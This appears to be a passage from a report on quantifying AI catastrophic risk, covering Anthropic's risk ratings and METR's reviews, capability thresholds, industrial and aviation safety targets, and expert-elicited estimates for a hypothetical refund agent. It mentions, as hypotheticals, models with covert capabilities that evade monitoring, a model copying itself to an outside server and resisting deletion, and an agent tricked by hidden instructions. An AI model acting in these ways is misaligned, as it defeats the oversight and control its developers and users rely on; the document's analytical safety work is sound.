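Anthropic does quantify one phrase in February. It prioritizes sabotage scenarios that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. The figure describes how much harm sabotage would do if it happened, not how likely sabotage is. It is also relative to a baseline that the footnote doesn't give, so a 50% increase could take the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%, or from 10% to 15%.

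Without numbers, the history of the misalignment rating is hard to interpret:

- **October 2025.** In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible".
- **February 2026.** Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6.
- **April 2026.** For Claude Mythos, the rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models", as the blog harshitrathod.pages.dev (2026) quotes it.
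- **June 2026.** Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the document that accompanied Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had given the risk as "low", and the main text as "very low".
- **August 2026.** Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

In April the assessed risk went up but the category stayed the same. In August Anthropic changed the rating, even though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and made it mainly because it had become less certain. An instance of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, described the decision as "genuinely contested", with senior staff on both sides.

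A probability with a range could have shown changes in both the best guess and the confidence in it. In an invented example, Anthropic puts the risk at 0.1% in February, with a range of 0.05% to 0.2%, and at 0.1% in August, with a range of 0.01% to 1%. Readers could then see that the best guess was the same but the confidence had fallen. A move from "very low" to "low" looks like a plain increase in risk, and Axios reported it that way in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), which said the company had raised its "broad estimate" of the risk. The Next Web, though, explained that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence.

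Readers can also miss a one-step change in a rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, states that the automated R&D rating "stays at 'low'", although February's table lists it as "very low".

Anthropic's argument has more structure than its ratings. For misalignment that arises without anyone intending it, the August report adds up three kinds, each the product of three factors:

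risk = sum of (probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

"Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. Anthropic grades the parts as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's conclusion | Would safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
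| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The formula multiplies its terms, but words on an ordinal scale can't be multiplied. In the second row, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards prevent 60% of the harm, which leaves 5% × 40% = 2% of the possible harm. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 80%, which leaves 0.02%. Both readings are reasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of 100 even before the severity of the harm is estimated.

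The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the terms. He also found a problem with the ratings. Anthropic rates another part of the total, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so on any consistent scale the overall rating must be at least "low". Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low", but that makes sense only if "low" stands for a smaller risk when it describes a part than when it describes the whole.

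The structure is still valuable because critics can see which claims to challenge. Much of the argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their developer's wishes without leaving signs that monitoring would catch. Anthropic says that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" in the table, though each is graded only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself. Combining them into a stronger rating is reasonable if they could fail independently, but less so if one mistaken belief about covert capabilities would undermine several at once.

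The ratings show which threats Anthropic considers more serious and in which direction its view has moved. They can't be converted into probabilities, and another company's "low" may not mean the same thing. They also cover only catastrophic risks, so if the hypothetical refund agent runs on a Claude model, the retailer can't use a "very low" rating to estimate how many wrongful payments to expect.

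### METR's reviews of the R&D rating

In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February rating for automated R&D. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was "very low". METR concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support that claim.

The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about what the model could do. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with questions that were too coarse, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a negative one. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all agreed, as many as 17% of staff could have held the opposite view. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument did not account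 for the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release. This included METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but readers in February had little reason to trust it.

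Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, which METR reviewed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reaching the same verdict. By August Anthropic had also updated the R&D threshold itself. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines either that its models could replace its whole research staff, or that AI progress has doubled and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible.

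"Doubled" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubled progress would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year. Doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

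Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also said that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements because models were already scoring near the top. METR has had the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

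In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a model can have the capabilities the threshold describes without being likely to cause a catastrophe.

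The same day, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's comparison period may not match Anthropic's baseline, which is progress without significant help from AI. Even if they do match, the range neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out.

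The consequences of a result like this depend on who has the burden of proof. Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it would trigger safeguards. Under the wording of version 3.4, the threshold is met only when Anthropic determines that it is. Automation only has to be a plausible explanation for the doubling, but Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling itself.

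Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

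### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI defines severe harm partly in numbers, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this definition specifies a consequence but not its probability.

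OpenAI has also made a "cannot rule out" decision. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs early-warning tests with alert levels set below the critical level, to give the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches it. A model that sets off an alert may not have reached the critical level, so a headline about an "alert" can overstate what the test found.

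The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, the group that the 10²⁵ FLOP rule is meant to identify. Developers who sign it normally define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must refer to capabilities and may also use risk estimates, so a developer can comply with tiers that don't specify a probability of harm.

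SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, examined how such frameworks compare with risk management in other safety-critical industries. In December 2025 it scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. The scores reflect SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain. Among other gaps, it found that almost all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be. A company could state the limit it would accept before it knew how to show that it met it, even if developers object that nobody yet knows how to calculate such probabilities well.

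### Whether thresholds are good triggers

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can use them now, when nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A developer can test a model's abilities in the weeks before release and act on the result, as Anthropic did in 2025. Thresholds also give critics a specific claim to dispute. METR could argue that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but it would have been much harder to show that a risk rating of "low" was wrong.

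However, ability is only one part of risk. Two models with the same test results can pose very different risks if one has working filters and the other has a gap like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms. When Anthropic discovered that gap, it revised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", although the model's abilities had not changed.

The developers' incentives are a more serious problem. A company that declares a threshold crossed may have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, and the same company writes the threshold, designs the tests and interprets the results. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August it reported that its models might provide significant uplift, meaning a significant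 increase in what such attackers could do, but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would at least have made it hard to rule out that the models had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. This may well be true, since "significant help" is vague and a good encyclopedia might provide it. But the change came when the old wording was becoming difficult to satisfy, and outsiders have no good way to tell a better definition from a more convenient one. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust or ignore a threshold when a model that has technically crossed it seems harmless, and to act as though an obviously risky model had crossed one even when it technically hasn't. He would rather they kept to the original thresholds, because a commitment made in advance is worth little if the company can reconsider it under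 pressure to release.

Anthropic's behaviour also fits the more reassuring half of his prediction. According to the news site gentic.news, the company deployed protective measures for both weapons thresholds with Claude Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only the lower one. The same article argues that a single high threshold biases decisions towards "not crossed", because any doubt about the evidence favours doing nothing. Intermediate warning levels would reduce this bias, since each would trigger a less demanding response that the developer would have less reason to resist.

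Anthropic had already tried something similar for automated R&D. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold then in force was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It is much easier to tell whether a new model is better than an old one than whether it could dramatically accelerate AI research, and writing a report costs far less than delaying a release.

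## Attaching a numerical target to a tier

Turning a tier into a number has to begin with a risk threshold, which is the highest probability of a harm of a given severity that someone will accept from a system. Almost none of the leading AI developers say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they refused to release a model. Setting a threshold requires no failure data, but checking a system against it does.

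For decades, industrial engineers and aircraft makers have attached a maximum failure rate to most of their categories, which otherwise look much like AI risk tiers.

### Safety integrity levels

Many factories have automatic protection, such as a device that opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers give each such safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines these levels. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several ways to choose a level.

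One method is the risk graph, a decision tree with four questions. In a version published by the engineering company ABB, the assessor asks how severe the consequences would be, how long people are exposed to the danger, whether they could avoid it, and how often the dangerous event would occur without the safety function. The first three answers lead to a row of the chart, and the fourth selects the SIL within that row. For example, one row gives SIL 3 if the event would be fairly frequent, SIL 2 if it would be less frequent, and SIL 1 if it would be rare. At the severe end of the chart, a single safety function isn't enough, and the engineers have to add other protection.

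Up to this point, the assessor has done much the same as someone who scores an AI agent with a questionnaire. But each SIL also has a band of allowed failure rates:

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
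| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can also calculate the level directly. Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat dangerously once in 10 years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one such accident in 5,000 years. The protection must then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which is in the SIL 2 band. A risk graph builds this arithmetic into the definitions of its answers. IEC describes setting those definitions so that even a plant at the worst end of every range would stay within the tolerable risk, which makes the method stricter than necessary for most plants.

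The result is a target, so a reactor's protection can have a SIL 2 requirement before anyone has built it, and the requirement stays the same however well the finished device works. To show that the device meets the target, engineers can estimate fairly accurately how often its hardware will wear out or break at random. But software errors belong to what IEC calls systematic failures, whose probability nobody can quantify in general. A second identical computer protects against a burnt-out chip but does little about a bug, because both machines run the same faulty code.

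IEC deals with this by convention. A manufacturer that meets all the requirements in the standard, including those for avoiding design mistakes, may claim that the safety function achieves its target failure rate. This numerical claim therefore depends partly on how carefully people worked.

### One in a billion flight hours

In aviation, the category comes from the severity of a failure. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, sets out five classes:

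| Class | Typical effect | Limit on average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion |

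The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the fairly rough calculation behind the last figure. Aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. The goal was for all systems together to cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could kill people, so the limit for each was a hundredth of that rate. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each only just met its limit, the total rate would be ten times the goal.

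In addition to setting numerical limits, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Meeting the limits provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies with the rule, because the calculations are uncertain and depend on assumptions that the manufacturer has to justify.

The industry has given up on calculating a failure rate for software. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a page from a company that sells testing tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will cause failures. Testing can't establish the rate either, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to log a billion hours.

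Developers instead follow DO-178C, which prescribes how to develop and check the software. The severity of the possible failure determines the software level, from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, similarly starts from the worst credible failure. Each DO-178C level has a list of objectives for planning, development, verification and quality assurance. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce evidence of having done so. A developer who wants to reuse Level C software in a Level A role has to bring the work behind it up to Level A, even if the software has never failed.

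Level A therefore indicates how thoroughly the developer worked, but nobody has measured whether the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The method also depends on rating the severity of a failure correctly. If a manufacturer underrates it, as Boeing did with a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, the failure limit and the development requirements will both be too lax.

### The Oxford proposal for AI

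A June 2025 memo on risk tiers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would make AI tiers work more like this. In it, Caputo and colleagues propose three kinds of tier, in order of preference.

Where analysts can estimate a risk, each tier should correspond to an X% chance of Y harm, measured in deaths, dollars or another unit. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start. Companies already report many attacks, and AI will probably enable small attacks on weak systems before large ones on strong systems, so analysts should get some data before the worst harm occurs. The memo gives no values for X and Y.

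If the estimates would be too uncertain, the developer should define tiers with scenarios. The top tier can be a complete scenario, with partial versions of it as lower tiers. In a hypothetical loss-of-control scenario, the top tier could be a model that copies itself to an outside server and resists deletion, and a lower tier could be a model that tries to copy itself but fails. These tiers at least describe harm, although they give no probability. The developer should base tiers on what a model can do only as a last resort.

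The proposal also includes safety buffers, or margins for measurement error. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of some harm in a year, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. A developer would then treat any estimate above about 0.33% as over the limit. If better methods cut the possible error to a factor of 1.5, the cut-off could rise to about 0.67%. This gives developers a reason to reduce uncertainty, which they wouldn't have if they simply compared their best guess with the limit. Caputo and colleagues would require larger buffers in higher tiers, and stronger proof before anyone shrinks them.

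Once a tier has a numerical risk limit, a developer can choose the cheapest safeguards that keep the risk within it. This works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces the risk. While that remains difficult, Caputo and colleagues think regulators might do better to require certain safeguards regardless of cost, such as protection against theft of a model's weights.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

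A year earlier, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, had recommended a more cautious approach. They considered risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern the harm itself, but thought AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model. Their solution was to use risk thresholds mainly to work out where the capability thresholds should be. A company would do this in three steps:

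1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Model the ways in which a capability could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, given the safeguards.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most five successful ransomware attacks on hospitals a year. It estimates that criminals who would use the model make 1,000 attempts a year, so the model may raise their success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. The company sets its capability threshold at the test score where it expects a rise of that size. Staff who review a new model then only need to compare its test score with the threshold. If safeguards kept the model from being used in 80% of the attempts, it could help with only 200 of them, and the company could accept a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the success rate of those 200.

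A company that releases a model without stating a limit has still accepted some level of risk. Stating a limit of five attacks sounds callous, but Koessler and colleagues would rather companies make the choice openly. They also argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. And because different risks can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, a company can check that it is as strict about cyberattacks as it is about biological weapons.

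The most serious objection is that the estimates may be poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do but know less than governments about who might misuse them. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or have different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no assessor can easily control the total. These measures would help with bias but would not supply the missing data, so Koessler and colleagues' advice that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them seems right for catastrophic risks.

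Caputo and colleagues reverse the order of preference, with estimates first and capabilities last. The two proposals differ less in practice, because Caputo and colleagues use estimates only where the error is tolerable, and Koessler and colleagues would rely on estimates more as the estimates improve. Companies have been slow to adopt either proposal. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to define these by capability. SaferAI found that quantitative risk tolerances were lacking, which suggests that most of the companies did so. The EU's Code of Practice also allows thresholds based on capability.

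### Writing a limit that someone can check

"A 1% chance of serious harm" is too vague to use. Koessler and colleagues list several things that a limit has to specify.

The strictness of a numerical target depends partly on which scenarios it covers. The US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall strictness hardly changed, but someone who compared the old debris limit with the new one would think the rules had become three times looser.

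The period a limit covers also matters. A 12-month limit suits a company's planning but could miss a weapons project that takes three years. For harms that already happen without AI, the limit should normally cover the increase the AI system causes in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring that increase is less clear. If each developer counts only the risk its model adds beyond the risk from its competitors' models, all of them can stay within their limits while the total risk keeps growing.

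Other industries offer little help in choosing the number. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, apparently because they copied the figure from one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. That is a 100,000-fold range, so an AI developer could probably find a precedent for whatever number it prefers. The UK limit for transporting dangerous substances was at the lenient end, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was at the strict end.

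Some industries set two limits on risk. Nobody may operate a system whose risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must reduce it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This avoids treating a system just below the upper limit as if it needed no more work.

### Functional safety standards for AI

Engineers who want to use AI in a safety function can't yet rely on a finished standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, which describes methods without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions.

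A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to follow. The British standards body BSI says it is needed because existing functional safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside those standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026.

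IEC 61508 is also changing. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. The main changes listed by IEC (2026) include a clarified scope for AI and a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the capability its developers have achieved.

The scope depends on how the software technology is classified. In the 2024 technical report, class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no known set of methods is sufficient. A 2025 draft of the new edition, which BSI put out for comment, applied to class I, and to class II only with the extra requirements of TS 22440. A large language model would be hard to place in class I because engineers can't trace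 its behaviour to written requirements. For now, a conventional program that limits what the model can do is probably easier to assure than the model itself.

### Who may set the limit

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) lists inputs for deciding what risk is tolerable, including the law, regulators' guidelines, industry standards, independent expert advice, and discussions with the parties involved. It also gives importance to the views of the people exposed to the danger. An AI developer that sets its own limit on the risk of a catastrophe skips most of these inputs, even though nearly everyone who would be harmed is outside the company.

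Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set risk limits, and Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to settle how much risk society accepts. Both groups recognise that companies know the technology best. Koessler and colleagues still encourage companies to start setting limits now, which is sensible as long as nobody takes a company's provisional limit as evidence that the public has accepted the risk.

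Caputo and colleagues describe damage to fundamental rights as seemingly "inherently qualitative". Such harms can be hard to measure, but some can be counted. For example, an auditor could compare how often the invented refund agent refuses valid requests from customers of different ethnic groups. It is harder to say what a limit on these harms would mean. If the retailer announced that it would tolerate 20 discriminatory refusals a year, the customers affected could reply that they have a right to equal treatment, and that savings for other customers don't compensate them.

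Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds draw most heavily on the principle of utility, which weighs total harms against total benefits. They note that a regulator can set a stricter limit for vulnerable people, as US rules for oil and gas facilities do near schools, hospitals and prisons. The stricter limit protects these people better but still accepts some harm to them.

Aviation offers a more useful precedent. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from its probability limits because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The retailer could similarly keep data about ethnicity away from the agent and let every customer appeal to a person. It could still count unequal refusals to see whether these rules work, without declaring any number acceptable.

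### Two targets for the refund agent

The refund agent is in the high tier because it can pay customers without approval. Another agent might be there because it reads medical records, so a single target for the whole tier would make no sense. But a company can require everyone who runs a high-tier agent to name the main harms it could cause and set a target for each.

Suppose the retailer will tolerate at most $20,000 a year in wrongful payments. At the maximum of $500 each, that allows 40 payments, which it divides equally:

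- **Ordinary error:** at most 20 wrongful payments a year, or 1 in 10,000 requests. An example is a refund that the agent makes after misreading the date on a genuine receipt.
- **Deliberate fraud:** at most 20 wrongful payments a year. Examples are refunds for forged receipts or in response to hidden instructions.

The retailer is entitled to choose these numbers because the money at risk is its own. It would have a weaker claim to decide alone how many customers' addresses the agent may leak, since the customers would bear that harm.

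The targets are separate because ordinary errors and fraud behave differently. Ordinary errors should occur at a fairly steady rate if the agent and its customers stay much the same. Fraud depends on people who look for weaknesses and share what they find. Older industries offer less guidance on deliberate misuse. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events that manufacturers must consider. The IEC's new edition requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but otherwise refers them to security standards.

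The fraud target also has no obvious rate per request, because the rate depends on how often fraudsters try. The agent and the retailer's other checks have to stop 80% of attempts if there are 100 a year, and 99.8% if there are 10,000. A single trick that spreads on a forum and leads to 2,000 payments in a weekend would use up a century's allowance. Many safety regulators set a separate limit for single events that kill several people, and the retailer could likewise cap the agent's total daily payouts.

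The retailer should also decide in advance how to classify doubtful cases, such as when a customer exaggerates a defect. Otherwise, someone about to miss one target can move payments into the other category.

Units can mislead as well. Because the agent handles about 23 requests an hour, its SIL would depend on its failures per hour. Twenty failures a year is about 0.0023 an hour, more than 200 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1. A vendor might be tempted to advertise the agent as on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is one failure in 10,000 uses, but that boundary applies only to a function needed at most once a year. The retailer also has to say whether the limit changes if its business grows. At 400,000 requests a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 40 ordinary errors, while a limit of 20 a year would require the agent to halve its error rate.

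## Estimating risk with a scenario model and expert judgement

The retailer in the invented example will tolerate at most 20 fraudulent refunds a year, but it can't predict the number from past data alone. Its refund agent is new, few people have tried to trick it, and the next trick may be nothing like the last one. AI developers have the same problem with much larger harms, such as criminals using a model to sabotage a power plant. Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the probability of reactor accidents without waiting for them to happen.

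Probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method, breaks a rare event into a sequence of steps that are easier to estimate. Analysts use records to estimate a step when they have them and ask experts when they don't. If any step relies on an expert's guess, the total does too, so the result is an elicited estimate even if other steps have good data.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues at SaferAI set out a version of this method for AI:

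1. Choose the scenarios to model. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score. The change is the uplift.
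6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

When the harm comes from people misusing a model, the factors in step 2 fit into one formula:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 fraudsters each try to trick the refund agent four times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the retailer the full $500. The expected harm is 100 × 4 × 0.02 × $500 = $4,000 a year, from eight wrongful payments. The formula counts attackers and attempts per attacker separately because AI could lead more people to try an attack and also let experienced criminals attack more often.

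No analyst can model every scenario. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type in cybersecurity alone, and kept a few that were plausible, had happened before or looked likely to benefit from AI. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones. They think the bias is acceptable for a 12-month forecast, but it would matter more over a longer period.

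Splitting an attack into steps and estimating the probability of each makes the individual questions easier to answer. If an attack needs three steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have worked, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If attackers can try three independent routes, each with a 50% chance, and need only one to work, they succeed 87.5% of the time. But too much detail can make the total less accurate. A specialist may know roughly how often a government's hackers get into a network without knowing how they do it. If she has to estimate each method separately, her total will omit any methods that nobody listed. Specialists may also picture different attacks as they answer, in which case their combined estimate doesn't describe any one attack.

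The baseline comes from incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviews it. Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review would catch mistakes by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, as well as the written reasons for those three. He objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer, but other analysts could easily repeat it with theirs.

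The link between a benchmark score and a real attack is harder to check. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding task is the hardest one its AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The expert answers the same question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, an analyst can then use its score to get a new risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

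### Asking experts for a range

Murray and colleagues collect these judgements with the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first answers alone, which makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway everyone else. The group then discusses the answers, the experts revise their own, and an analyst combines the revised versions.

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The first three numbers are called a three-point estimate. People tend to be overconfident when asked for a range at a fixed level of confidence, so the protocol lets experts choose the range first and then state their confidence in it.

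A best guess is usually the value an expert thinks most likely, which can be far below the average. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues fit a curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Here "lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest values on the curve. For example, a hypothetical ransomware attack most likely costs its victim $100,000 but could cost anything from $10,000 to $5 million. The mean is about $900,000, nine times the most likely figure, so an analyst who multiplied everyone's best guesses would leave out most of the expected damage.

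### Does the refund agent meet its fraud target?

Suppose the retailer's fraud specialists expect 400 attempts a year and think that 2% will succeed, with a range of 0.5% to 8%.

| | Chance of success | Wrongful payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible | 0.5% | 2 |
| Best guess | 2% | 8 |
| Highest plausible | 8% | 32 |

The specialists haven't shown that the agent meets its target of 20. The best guess is well below 20, but the agent meets the target only if no more than 5% of attempts succeed, and the specialists consider 8% plausible.

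The retailer should be more worried if the specialists are less sure of their range. If they are 90% sure, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 14% chance that the true average is above 20 a year. If they are only 70% sure of the same range, the chance is about 25%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives the range without the confidence.

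The number of attempts is also uncertain. Suppose the specialists are 90% sure that it lies between 200 and 800. Multiplying the two lowest values gives one wrongful payment a year and multiplying the two highest gives 64, but either result would require both factors to be extreme at once. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for how unlikely such combinations are. A computer draws a number of attempts and a success rate at random from the specialists' curves, multiplies them, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the specialists are 90% sure of both ranges, 90% of the results would fall between about 1.7 and 38 wrongful payments a year, and about 17% would exceed 20.

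This simulation treats the number of attempts and the success rate as independent, which is doubtful because more people try a trick once it works. If the two always rose and fell together, 90% of the results would again fall between 1 and 64, and the chance of missing the target would be about 23%. Murray and colleagues also leave this connection out of their models, although they expect attacks with a better chance of success to attract more attackers.

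Rare disasters can distort the estimate even more. A 1% yearly chance of the forum scenario, with its 2,000 payments, would by itself use up the whole target. A specialist thinking of ordinary fraudsters probably won't include this in her range. Murray and colleagues think their method underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

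The calculation helps the retailer decide what to investigate. The plausible success rates span a factor of 16 and the plausible numbers of attempts only a factor of four, so the retailer should start with the success rate. It could pay testers to attack the agent and count how often they get money. This would replace the specialists' judgement with a measured rate, at least for the tricks the testers know.

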